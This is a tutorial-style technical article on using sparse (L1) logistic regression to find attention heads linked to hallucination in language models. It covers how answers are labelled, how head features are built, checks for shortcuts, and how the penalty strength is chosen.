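# Finding hallucination-related attention heads in language models with sparse regression

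## What the method looks for, and why it uses a sparse model

Large language models sometimes produce fluent text that is false or that isn't supported by the material the user supplied. Researchers call this hallucination. Several groups have looked inside models for a cause or warning sign of it, and one place to look is in components called attention heads. The method takes a set of answers, some hallucinated and some not, measures every head on every answer, and fits a regression limited to a few heads. The heads that the regression keeps are candidates for closer study.

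### What an attention head computes

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Each layer adds to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes an attention head as a unit that reads from the residual streams of the current and earlier tokens and writes to the current token's stream.

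The head starts by scoring the tokens it can read from. One learned matrix turns the current token's vector into a query, and another turns each available token's vector into a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length, gives a raw score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. A third matrix produces a value vector for each token, which holds what the head can pass on from it. The head averages the value vectors using the attention weights. Finally an output projection, a fourth matrix, brings the average back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds it in. At position i, the head therefore writes

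output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (vⱼ W_O)

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, vⱼ is the value vector of token j, and W_O is the head's output projection. After the last layer one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. Since every head's output enters the stream by addition, each head contributes directly to those scores, besides whatever later layers do with its output.

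An attention head can put a large weight on the evidence for an answer and still add almost nothing to the answer's score. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is "Yuki" and whose evidence is a phrase about the Eiffel Tower. One head puts a weight of 0.30 on the phrase, but its output adds roughly zero to the score of "Yuki". Another head puts a weight of only 0.08 on the phrase and adds 1.3. The regression receives a number for each head, called a head feature. This number can measure either the head's attention weights or its output, and the choice affects which heads stand out.

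Even small models have hundreds of heads. Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, has 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 in total, according to the model table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 32 layers of 32 heads for the 8B model (1,024 heads) and 126 layers of 128 heads for the 405B model (16,128 heads). The notation (14, 7) means head 7 of layer 14. Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, whose hidden units, the model's neurons, far outnumber the heads.

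### Two kinds of hallucination

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations. A factuality hallucination is an error the model makes when it has no source text and must rely on what it learned in training, such as recalling the wrong author of a novel or making one up. In a faithfulness hallucination, the model contradicts or adds to the facts in its input, for example when summarizing a contract.

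An answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to its source. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, give the example of a passage that says Google was founded in 2001. A model that answers 1998 is correct but unfaithful to the passage. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, formalise the difference as two rules. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination unless the reference supports every claim in it. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific factual claim that is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore a hallucination under the first rule but not under the second.

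The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are common in this literature, but papers don't always use them the same way. Hajji and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as a failure of stored knowledge. Valjakka and colleagues follow an older usage, in which it is an addition that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

Some evidence suggests that different heads matter for each kind of hallucination. Gema and colleagues disabled 50 heads in Qwen3-8B that help retrieve information from a long input. The model's score on a retrieval test fell from 0.401 to zero, while its recall of facts from memory and its arithmetic stayed at their normal level. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) likewise reports that all but one of the models it covers activate different heads for tasks that draw on stored knowledge and tasks that depend on the context. Neither result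 is about hallucination, but they show that recalling facts and reading from the context normally rely on partly separate heads. This makes separate heads for the two kinds of failure likely but does not prove it.

Work on detection supports the same conclusion. Hajji and colleagues found that semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary, detected hallucinations best when the model lacked a fact. It did poorly when the input was contradictory or incomplete, because the model then gave much the same wrong answer each time. Scores based on attention to the input did better in those cases. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) divides hallucinations into four regimes, including wrong knowledge, distraction by the context and unstable inference, and ties each to a failure at a different component.

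The regression can only find heads that behave differently on correct and hallucinated answers, and some false recall may produce little difference. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal signals mostly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, and that the model produces falsehoods based on strong associations through much the same internal process as true facts. If the training set contains several kinds of hallucination, the regression may select a mix of heads that doesn't describe any one kind well.

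### Logistic regression with few heads

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, applies it to one number per head, a measure of how concentrated the head's attention is. For Llama-3.2-3B the model has the form

p = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₇₂x₆₇₂)

where x₁ to x₆₇₂ are the head features for one answer, the coefficients w and the constant b come from the fit, and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In van Dijk's set-up p is the probability that the answer is correct; other studies predict hallucination instead, which only reverses the signs.

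The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Van Dijk reports an AUROC of 0.835 for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy is easier to misread. If 90% of a model's answers are correct, a classifier that labels every answer correct is 90% accurate, even though it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

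Ordinary logistic regression gives nearly every head a non-zero coefficient. An L1 penalty (the lasso) adds a term to the loss proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. A head keeps a non-zero coefficient only if it improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty, and the rest get exactly zero.

The first reason to use a sparse model is statistical. Van Dijk's run on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had 672 heads but only 216 examples. With more features than examples, an unpenalised regression can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit isn't evidence that the heads are related to hallucination. The imbalance is far worse for neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) used 348,160 neuron features with 2,000 samples per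 dataset.

The other reasons are practical. A person can usefully examine what ten heads attend to, layer by layer, but not what a thousand do. A short list also gives an experimenter something to intervene on. There are more than a trillion ways to choose five heads out of 672, too many to test, but testing one proposed group takes only a handful of runs. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of regression to neurons. They wanted a sparse set for both purposes, as readable indicators and as precise points of intervention.

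The penalty produces a short list of heads whether or not the model concentrates the signal in a few of them. The list is short at least partly because of the penalty the analyst chose, so its length is not evidence that hallucination has few sources.

### Prediction, localisation and causation

A sparse selection invites three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the selected heads predict hallucination. A good AUROC on held-out answers is enough to support it.

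A stronger claim is that the signal is localised, meaning that these heads carry it and others do not. If so, a fresh sample of questions should lead to much the same selection of heads, and a classifier without these heads should do worse. Van Dijk tested the second prediction on TriviaQA by removing the 50 top-ranked heads from the classifier's inputs. AUROC rose from 0.858 to 0.872, so the remaining heads evidently held the same information.

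If the heads cause hallucination, changing them would change how often the model hallucinates. Gao and colleagues say that predictive accuracy shows correlation and that a causal claim requires intervention. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes five increasingly strong claims: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. Removing a head and seeing the answers change shows only an intervention effect, since the removal might disrupt the model in general.

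A head's attention can predict hallucination without causing it. Suppose that head (14, 7) puts an average weight of 0.60 on the preceding token when the model answers correctly and 0.40 when it hallucinates. This example is invented but realistic, since Hajji and colleagues describe earlier work that found such drops in a small subset of "uncertainty-aware" heads. Suppose also that the weight drops because an earlier layer fails to retrieve the fact, so the residual stream reaches layer 14 without a clear answer in it. The same failure leads to the wrong answer by a separate route.

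The head is then a good predictor, and the regression selects it. But its output does not favour any candidate answer, and no later component uses it. Setting the output to zero leaves the model's answers unchanged, including the hallucinations. Heads (13, 2) and (16, 20) also respond to the same failed retrieval, and their outputs rise and fall with that of (14, 7). The L1 penalty kept (14, 7) because that head fitted this sample slightly better. With another few hundred questions, it might have kept (13, 2) instead.

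The regression can also miss a head that contributes to hallucination. A head might push the model, equally on every question, towards answering with a name instead of "I don't know". Removing it would reduce hallucination, but its feature would be the same for correct and incorrect answers, so it would not help the regression distinguish them.

Internal features can predict a model's output without causing it, though most examples come from classifiers on features other than attention heads. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a linear classifier on the internal states of Minerva-7B separated true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77. An ablation based on that classifier changed the model's output in only 3 cases, no better than a control with an unrelated token. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) got a more mixed result for a truth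 classifier on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing features that mattered to both the classifier and the model flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the classifier and 1% for random features. A predictive set can therefore contain causal parts, but the regression weights alone do not identify them.

The closest parallel for heads is from biology. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranks the 324 heads of a gene-expression model by how well their attention recovers known regulatory links between genes. The top-ranked heads mattered less to the model's predictions than random heads did. Removing 20 random heads caused a small but statistically clear drop in performance.

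### Two regression designs

The design so far is observational, meaning that the language model runs normally, without any changes to its heads. Each row of data is one answer, each column is one head's feature, and the outcome is whether the answer was labeled a hallucination. Collecting the data takes little compute because one pass through the language model yields the features of every head, but the regression coefficients can only describe associations between those features and hallucination.

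The second design is an experiment. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switch off a random set of heads, measure the model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and repeat with other random sets. Each row is now one damaged version of the model, each column records whether a given head was off (1) or on (0), and the outcome is the accuracy. A lasso then estimates how much each head's absence raises or lowers accuracy. Because the heads are chosen at random, a coefficient estimates the effect of removing a head, provided that the effects of several removals roughly add up. This design could detect the invented head that pushes towards an answer on every question.

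This design takes more compute, because every row requires running the model on the whole question set. Bair and colleagues used it to look for heads behind mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming, so applying it to hallucination would mean recording the hallucination rate as the outcome instead. They also found "universal" heads whose removal harms many abilities at once. Removing such a head could raise the hallucination rate simply by making the model worse at everything.

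For the observational design, the procedure runs in this order:

1. Collect the model's answers to a set of questions and label each one as hallucinated or not, under a stated rule.
2. Compute one or more features for every head on every answer.
3. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, and use held-out answers to choose the penalty strength and the cut-off for keeping a head.
4. Refit on resampled data and check whether the same heads come back.
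5. Intervene on the selected heads while the model runs, and compare the effect with that of a matched control, a random set of the same size and, where possible, from the same layers.

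## Labelling answers and measuring each head

The regression finds heads that predict the label. If the labelling rule partly measures something other than hallucination, such as wording or refusal, the regression will also find heads that predict that.

### Deciding which answers are hallucinated

String matching is a free and easily repeated way to label answers. Van Dijk marks a TriviaQA answer as correct if it contains any accepted form of the reference answer. This rule rejects a correct answer if its wording isn't on the list, and it would accept "It wasn't Paris" when the reference is "Paris". On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, van Dijk counts a reply without an answer letter as incorrect, so a formatting error can be labelled as a wrong answer even if the model had the relevant knowledge.

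A second language model can judge the answers instead. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare each answer with the reference, and checked a random subset of its decisions by hand. They dropped answers that GPT-4.1 labelled unverifiable and answers longer than 2,048 tokens. On 10,000 questions from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, this removed 2,468 answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 34 by Mistral-Nemo. If the regression then selected different heads in the two models, this could be partly because it was fitted to different questions for each.

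Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, labelled answers by text matching where that was enough, then with a model that tests whether one statement entails another, and then with GPT-4o-mini for the rest. People checked the answers that GPT-4o-mini marked as uncertain and discarded some of them. On a random sample of 800 answers, the final labels agreed with human labels 96.1% of the time.

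A labelling error rate of about 4% still matters when hallucinations are rare. In the data of Mi and colleagues, 1,363 of Llama-3.1-70B's 9,848 TriviaQA answers are labelled as hallucinated. If 3.9% of correct answers and 3.9% of hallucinated answers were mislabelled, about a quarter of those 1,363 would in fact be correct.

The hallucination rate can also change a lot with the set-up. Both teams ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. Binkowski and colleagues labelled 63% of the answers they kept as hallucinated, while Mi and colleagues labelled 33%. The different prompts they used may explain some of the gap. The labelling may also contribute, because Mi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to use its own knowledge as well as the reference, so it would accept a true answer that the reference lacks.

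Studies also differ in how many answers they collect per question. Van Dijk took one, always choosing the most likely next token. Cavus and colleagues sampled ten, with enough randomness for the answers to differ, and kept a question only if all ten were right or none were, so that a single lucky guess or slip couldn't decide the label.

The filter makes the dataset smaller, as Cavus and colleagues note. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time will get it right ten times in a row only about 35% of the time. The filter also changes what the labels mean. It keeps only facts that the model knows firmly and facts that it never produces, so the selected heads may track whether the model knows a fact rather than whether a particular answer is false. If the test set is filtered the same way, AUROC will probably be higher than on ordinary answers.

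In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) scored how closely each answer matched the reference. In one comparison, they counted answers scoring above 0.9 as correct and those below 0.1 as incorrect, and excluded the rest.

Refusals need a separate labelling rule. Cavus and colleagues count an explicit refusal as an incorrect answer, so a question the model declines ten times is labelled hallucinated even though the model made nothing up. With enough such questions, the regression could select heads involved in refusing. Dropping refusals avoids this, but it also removes questions that the model was right to decline because it could not answer them.

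Some studies have the model read prepared answers instead of writing its own. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 examples from HaluEval, half with the right answer and half with a hallucinated one. The labels come with the data, and the two classes are equal in size. However, a head may behave differently when the model reads a false answer than when it writes one.

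### Balancing and splitting the data

In Binkowski and colleagues' data, hallucination rates range from 12% on grade-school mathematics to 82% on a reading-comprehension set. Gao and colleagues trained on equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated answers. Binkowski and colleagues kept all the rows and weighted the classes so that each contributed equally to the loss. For Phi-3.5 on the mathematics set, 138 of the 1,157 answers were hallucinated, so each row labelled hallucinated, including any mislabelled ones, counts about 7.4 times as much as a row labelled correct.

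Both methods raise the predicted probability of hallucination. A classifier trained on balanced data will overstate the risk for a model that hallucinates 12% of the time. AUROC depends only on the ranking of answers, so this error doesn't affect it.

The split between training and test data matters just as much. Suppose a model often gets sports questions wrong and some heads respond to sports vocabulary. A random split puts sports questions in both sets, so those heads will predict errors well in both. At a minimum, all answers to one question should go in the same set. A stricter split holds out whole topics. MMLU, a set of exam questions that Mi and colleagues also use, makes this easy because it covers 57 subjects.

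Gao and colleagues came close to splitting by topic, training on TriviaQA and testing on biomedical questions and questions about things that don't exist. Van Dijk split the data at random but kept the proportion of correct answers the same in both parts.

### Which tokens to measure

Most tokens in an answer don't affect whether it is true. In "The author of the novel is Jane Austen", only the name can be wrong, and the other six words would be the same for any author. If a head behaves differently only on the name, averaging over all eight words reduces that difference to a quarter of its size. Gao and colleagues therefore measure the tokens that state the answer. Cavus and colleagues compute separate scores for answer tokens and other tokens.

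Van Dijk compared larger parts of the sequence. Features from the prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.767, and features from all the generated tokens gave 0.871. Combining the two gave 0.822, which is worse than using the generated tokens alone. The prompt-only result is still well above chance, so the heads' attention predicts errors before the model generates any tokens. This could be an early sign of uncertainty or could reflect the type of question, which is another reason to hold out whole topics.

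There is less evidence that the signal is concentrated on names and numbers. Van Dijk cites Orgad and colleagues, who found signals of truthfulness concentrated on answer tokens. In van Dijk's own data, names made up 73% of the words with the most extreme attention, compared with 67% of all words. The extreme group was only about 15 words, the top 1% of 1,445.

The right tokens can be difficult to find when the answer is wrong. An analyst can locate a correct answer by searching the text for the reference answer, but can't do the same for a wrong one, because nobody knows in advance what the model will generate. If the analyst uses different methods to locate correct and incorrect answers, the regression may pick up the difference between the methods. Asking for brief answers, as van Dijk does, largely avoids the problem.

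### Features computed from attention weights

Van Dijk's measure of concentration is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a head's attention from uniform attention. If the current token can attend to T tokens with weights a₁ to a_T, the divergence is

D = Σⱼ aⱼ log(aⱼ / (1/T)) = log T − H, where H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ

H is the entropy of the weights, which is largest when they are all equal. With eight tokens and natural logarithms, log T is 2.08. Uniform attention has an entropy of 2.08, so D is 0. If all the weight is on one token, the entropy is 0 and D is 2.08. If one token gets half the weight and the other seven share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.67 and D is 0.41.

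The divergence doesn't depend on which token gets the weight, so a head that concentrates on the evidence can have the same value as one that concentrates on a comma. Van Dijk suggests that hallucination could raise or lower the divergence, since attention may be diffuse when the model lacks the fact, or it may concentrate on a misleading token. The value also changes with the number of tokens. Half the weight on one token gives 0.41 with eight tokens but 1.61 with a hundred, so a longer prompt can raise the value even when the head behaves similarly.

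The lookback ratio compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far. Chuang and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in a detector called Lookback Lens, on the assumption that a hallucinating model relies less on the material it was given. For answer token i, let Pᵢ be the average weight on a prompt token and Rᵢ the average weight on an earlier answer token. Then

lookback ratioᵢ = Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Rᵢ)

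If 20 prompt tokens receive 0.8 of the attention and four answer tokens receive 0.2, the averages per token are 0.04 and 0.05. The ratio is therefore 0.44, even though most of the attention goes to the prompt. Binkowski and colleagues print the formula with the answer average, Rᵢ, in the numerator, which gives one minus the ratio used here. This reverses the sign of the regression coefficient, so signs are directly comparable between papers only if the papers define the ratio the same way.

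The ratio treats all prompt tokens alike, so a head that attends mostly to the marker at the start of the sequence gets a high ratio without using the source text. The ratio also suits summaries and questions about a document better than questions the model must answer from memory, with no evidence in the prompt. Mi and colleagues adapted it to factual questions by separately measuring the shares of attention that go to the system prompt, the question, the cue that starts the response, and the response so far.

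The sink score measures how much attention a token receives from the tokens after it. For token j in a sequence of T tokens,

sⱼ = (1 / (T − j)) Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹥ⱼ₎ aᵢⱼ

Binkowski and colleagues' version of the score also includes the token's attention to itself. A token with a high score is called an attention sink, and sinks tend to be tokens with little meaning, such as the opening marker, spaces and punctuation. Since every token has its own score, Binkowski and colleagues sort the scores within each head and keep the largest few. Keeping ten per head gives 6,720 columns for the 672 heads of Llama-3.2-3B. Sorting loses track of which token each score came from, so the feature can't distinguish a sink in the prompt from one in the answer.

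Vazhentsev and colleagues use a simpler number, the attention from each answer token to the token just before it. Over an answer of N tokens, the average is

(1 / (N − 1)) Σᵢ aᵢ,ᵢ₋₁, for i from 2 to N

When asked what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII, Llama-3.1-8B wrote "falcon", but the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 put fairly high attention weight on the preceding token until "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. Across more answers, the difference in attention weight between correct and incorrect answers was largest for the immediately preceding token, smaller for the one before that, and almost zero further back.

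This feature leaves out nearly everything the head does, including any attention to evidence in the prompt. The average is also undefined for a one-token answer, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test.

### Features computed from the head's output

All four attention features leave out the size of the value vectors. Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.9 and token B a weight of 0.1, but A's value vector has length 0.1 and B's has length 10. A adds a vector of length 0.09 to the head's output, while B adds one of length 1. The attention weights suggest that the head mainly uses A, but most of its output comes from B. This mismatch often occurs with sinks because, as Binkowski and colleagues note, tokens that attract attention without carrying meaning tend to have small value vectors.

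The head's output vector includes both the weights and the values. It has far too many numbers to serve as one feature, so Choi and colleagues train a small logistic probe on each head:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the head's output at the last answer token, θ is a vector of learned coefficients, and p is the probability that the answer is truthful. The head's score is the average validation accuracy over five folds, each of which splits the examples 4 to 1 into training and validation sets.

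That accuracy is one number per head for the whole dataset, so it can rank heads but can't be used as a regression column, which needs a value for each answer. An analyst could instead use each probe's value of p on each answer. Those values should come from a probe that was not trained on that answer, because otherwise heads whose probes overfit will look better than they are.

A probe of this kind can detect differences that don't appear in the attention weights. But it is harder to interpret, because θ is a direction in a space of about a hundred dimensions and doesn't describe a behaviour such as attending less to the previous token. The probe may also have learned to detect the topic or style of the answer instead of its truth.

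### Comparing features, and keeping heads separate

*Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, July 2026) compared several features under the same conditions in vision-language models, which take images as well as text and can describe objects that aren't in the image. The paper's own feature extends the lookback idea by recording how each head's attention divides between the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the answer so far. The table gives AUROC for one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on yes/no questions about objects and on captions.

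| Feature for each head | Yes/no questions | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Division of attention among four sources | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Share of attention on the image | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Full output vector | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Divergence from uniform | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Largest weight on one part of the image, relative to all image attention | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Size of the value vector alone | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The four-source feature came first in 21 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of the margins are small, though, and the features have different numbers of columns. The weak result for value size suggests it is of little use without the attention weights. The classifier used a squared penalty, which doesn't remove heads, so the comparison shows how much signal each feature carries but not which feature gives the best short list of heads.

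Wang and colleagues also found that the association between image attention and hallucination had opposite signs on the yes/no questions and the captions. Even within one dataset, some heads attended more to the image during hallucination and others less. If two datasets are pooled and a head's feature is associated with hallucination in opposite directions, the effects can cancel out, and the L1 penalty may drop a head that is informative in both.

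For the same reason, averaging the heads within a layer loses signal. On captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, AUROC was 0.83 with layer averages and 0.93 with separate heads. Separate heads did better in all 24 combinations, although the gain for the same model on yes/no questions was only about 0.02. Vazhentsev and colleagues similarly found that averaging over a whole layer of a text model hid most of the difference visible in a single head. These results support giving each head its own column, but they don't show that a handful of heads would be enough.

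### Pooling and standardising

A feature has a value at every token, but an observational regression on whole answers needs one value per answer. The mean is the usual choice, although it can hide a brief change on one word. The maximum keeps such a change but tends to rise with answer length, because longer answers have more chances to produce a high value. In van Dijk's test on TriviaQA, switching from the mean to the maximum lowered AUROC from 0.858 to 0.795. Van Dijk concludes that the signal comes from consistent behaviour rather than isolated spikes. This conclusion is in some tension with another result in the same paper, that correct and incorrect answers differ most in their extreme values.

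Choi and colleagues avoid pooling by reading only the last answer token, assuming it summarises everything before it. Wang and colleagues give each token of interest its own row. This shows where a hallucination occurs, but tokens from the same answer are not independent examples, so they should stay on the same side of the split.

The features then need a common scale. A feature that varies only between 0 and 0.05 needs a much larger coefficient than one that varies between 0 and 2 to have the same effect. The L1 penalty would therefore tend to drop the first head only because its values are small. The standard remedy is to subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both computed from the training data only.

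Wang and colleagues used the mean and standard deviation of faithful tokens instead, so that each value measures how far a head deviates from its normal behaviour. This made almost no difference to AUROC, because their classifier already standardised its inputs.

### Checking for shortcuts

A classifier can score well by using a simple property that happens to correlate with the label. Van Dijk tested several such properties on TriviaQA, using each one alone to rank the answers. The AUROC was 0.44 for prompt length, 0.48 for the number of digits, 0.54 for a final punctuation mark, and 0.36 for answer length.

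Van Dijk treats all of these as close to chance or weakly reversed. But an AUROC of 0.36 means that longer answers were more often wrong, and ranking shorter answers as more likely to be correct would give 0.64. That is well below the full classifier's 0.835, but length could still account for part of the result, especially since the divergence depends on length. Adding length as an unpenalized column would show how much the heads add beyond it. Comparing only answers of similar length would also help separate the two effects.

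Prepared answers can differ in form as well as correctness. Of the two HaluEval answers that Choi and colleagues print as examples, the correct one is just "Isla Fisher", while the hallucinated one is a full sentence. If that pattern is common in the dataset, a probe could do well by detecting full sentences. For another dataset, Choi and colleagues kept only question-answering examples to avoid overly long responses.

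Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with their yes/no questions, because they fed the model both "Yes" and "No" for each one. A classifier that used only the answer word scored exactly 0.5. Their detector also worked about as well on the "Yes" rows or the "No" rows alone, so it wasn't relying on the answer word. To compare head behaviour on captions, they matched each hallucinated word with a nearby faithful word in the same caption, since attention changes with position.

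Shuffling the labels tests the procedure itself. Van Dijk reports a shuffled result of 0.50, but only for answer length, which doesn't test the classifier with 672 heads. A full check would shuffle the labels, repeat every step from standardising to selecting heads, and score the result on held-out answers. The AUROC should average 0.5 over many shuffles. A higher figure suggests a leak, for instance from choosing the heads on the whole dataset before splitting it. Counting how many heads the regression keeps with shuffled labels is also useful, because keeping a similar number with the real labels would not be evidence that those heads are related to hallucination.

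## Fitting the model and choosing the penalty and cut-off

Once every answer has a label and every head has a standardised feature, fitting the model means finding the constant b and the coefficients w that minimise the penalised loss. The analyst has to choose the strength of the penalty and, after fitting, which of the heads with non-zero coefficients to count as selected. Both choices can greatly change the final list of heads.

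### The penalised loss

For answer i, let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is hallucinated and 0 if it is correct, and let pᵢ be the probability of hallucination that the model predicts. With n answers, the loss is

−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first part is the average log loss, which is small when the predictions match the labels. A hallucinated answer has a loss of 0.11 if its predicted probability of hallucination is 0.9, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. The second part is the L1 penalty. A coefficient of 0.3 adds 0.3λ to it. The penalty normally excludes the constant b.

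Van Dijk, and Gao and colleagues, write the same loss with a sum over the answers instead of an average. Within one dataset this only rescales λ, but across datasets of different sizes the same λ gives different penalty strengths.

### Why some coefficients are exactly zero

Take a head whose coefficient is currently zero. Moving the coefficient slightly away from zero, in the better direction, lowers the log loss at a rate of |gⱼ|, where

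gⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ (yᵢ − pᵢ)

Moving head j's coefficient away from zero can reduce the prediction loss at an initial rate of at most |gⱼ|, where gⱼ is the average product of the head's feature and the current prediction error. The same move raises the L1 penalty at a rate of λ, however small the move is. If |gⱼ| is no larger than λ, no move reduces the total loss, so the coefficient stays at exactly zero. A squared (L2) penalty has a slope of zero at zero, so a head with even a faint association with hallucination gets a small non-zero coefficient.

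The arithmetic is easiest to follow in ordinary least-squares regression with standardised features that don't correlate with one another. If zⱼ is the coefficient without any penalty, the L1 solution is

wⱼ = sign(zⱼ) × max(|zⱼ| − λ, 0)

This operation is called soft-thresholding. It moves every raw value towards zero by λ and stops at zero. A squared penalty of (λ/2) Σⱼ wⱼ² instead divides every raw value by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.2, the results are:

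| Raw value | L1 penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.10 |
| −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

The L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. The raw value of 0.50 is 1.7 times as large in magnitude as −0.30, but after soft-thresholding the ratio is 3. An L1 fit therefore exaggerates how much stronger the leading heads are than the rest.

Real heads are correlated, and logistic regression has no formula this simple. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, solve the problem by repeated approximation. Their algorithm replaces the logistic loss near the current solution with a weighted least-squares problem, then updates one coefficient at a time. For each feature, it computes a raw value from what the other features leave unexplained and soft-thresholds it. It cycles through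 the features until the coefficients settle, then recomputes the approximation at the new solution.

A head's coefficient depends on what information it adds to that from the other heads in the model. A head that predicts hallucination well on its own can still get a coefficient of zero if another head carries the same information.

### The path of solutions

If λ is large enough, every coefficient is zero and the model predicts the same probability for every answer, namely the share h of answers that are hallucinated. The smallest λ with this result is

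λ_max = maxⱼ |(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ (yᵢ − h)|

which is the largest |gⱼ| when all the coefficients are zero. *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies* gives the equivalent threshold for a related model.

For a single head, the quantity inside the bars equals h(1 − h) times the difference between the head's mean on hallucinated answers and its mean on correct ones. If the largest such difference is 0.8 standard deviations, λ_max is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 when half the answers are hallucinated and about 0.084 when only 12% are. As λ falls below λ_max, the head with the largest difference in means enters the model first.

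More heads enter as λ falls further. A head can also drop out when heads that entered later jointly replace it, so the list at one λ isn't always contained in the list at a smaller one. The sequence of solutions is called the regularisation path. For logistic regression the path is curved, so software computes it only at a grid of λ values. Friedman and colleagues typically use 100 values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from λ_max down to a thousandth of it, which makes each value about 7% smaller than the one before. Each fit starts from the previous solution, so the whole path takes little computation.

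Their example is a linear regression on a leukaemia dataset with 72 observations of 3,571 genes. The lasso kept at most 72 genes, one per observation, while the squared penalty gave all 3,571 a non-zero coefficient. The same limit means that an L1 fit in van Dijk's TruthfulQA run, which had 216 examples, could keep at most 216 of the 672 heads, however many were related to the label. With more features than examples, the path also can't reach λ = 0, because the coefficients grow without limit as the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1.

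### C, sample size and software defaults

Binkowski and colleagues fitted their regressions with scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. It sets the penalty through C, the inverse of λ, and a larger C keeps more heads. The trap is that this λ applies to the summed loss. As scikit-learn's *Scaling the regularization parameter for SVCs* explains for a related classifier, the summed loss grows as the analyst adds samples, while the penalty doesn't. The formula in the documentation of scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* accordingly divides the penalty by the number of samples. In terms of the average loss used above,

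λ = 1 / (nC)

With C = 1, λ is 0.005 for 200 answers and 0.0005 for 2,000, so the same C gives a penalty per answer that is ten times weaker on the larger dataset. Binkowski and colleagues report a single value, C = 0.75, for all their datasets, which range from 763 to 5,195 answers for Llama-3.2-3B. The penalty per answer was therefore nearly seven times weaker on the largest dataset than on the smallest, so differences in how many features the fits kept could partly reflect dataset size.

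The problem also arises within a single study that uses cross-validation. With five folds, each fit uses 80% of the data, so refitting on all the data with the chosen C weakens the penalty per answer by 20%. Mueller and Grobler discuss this in a scikit-learn example. The simplest remedy is to choose λ for the average loss and recompute C for each fit. A paper that reports C should also report n, since the strength of the penalty depends on both.

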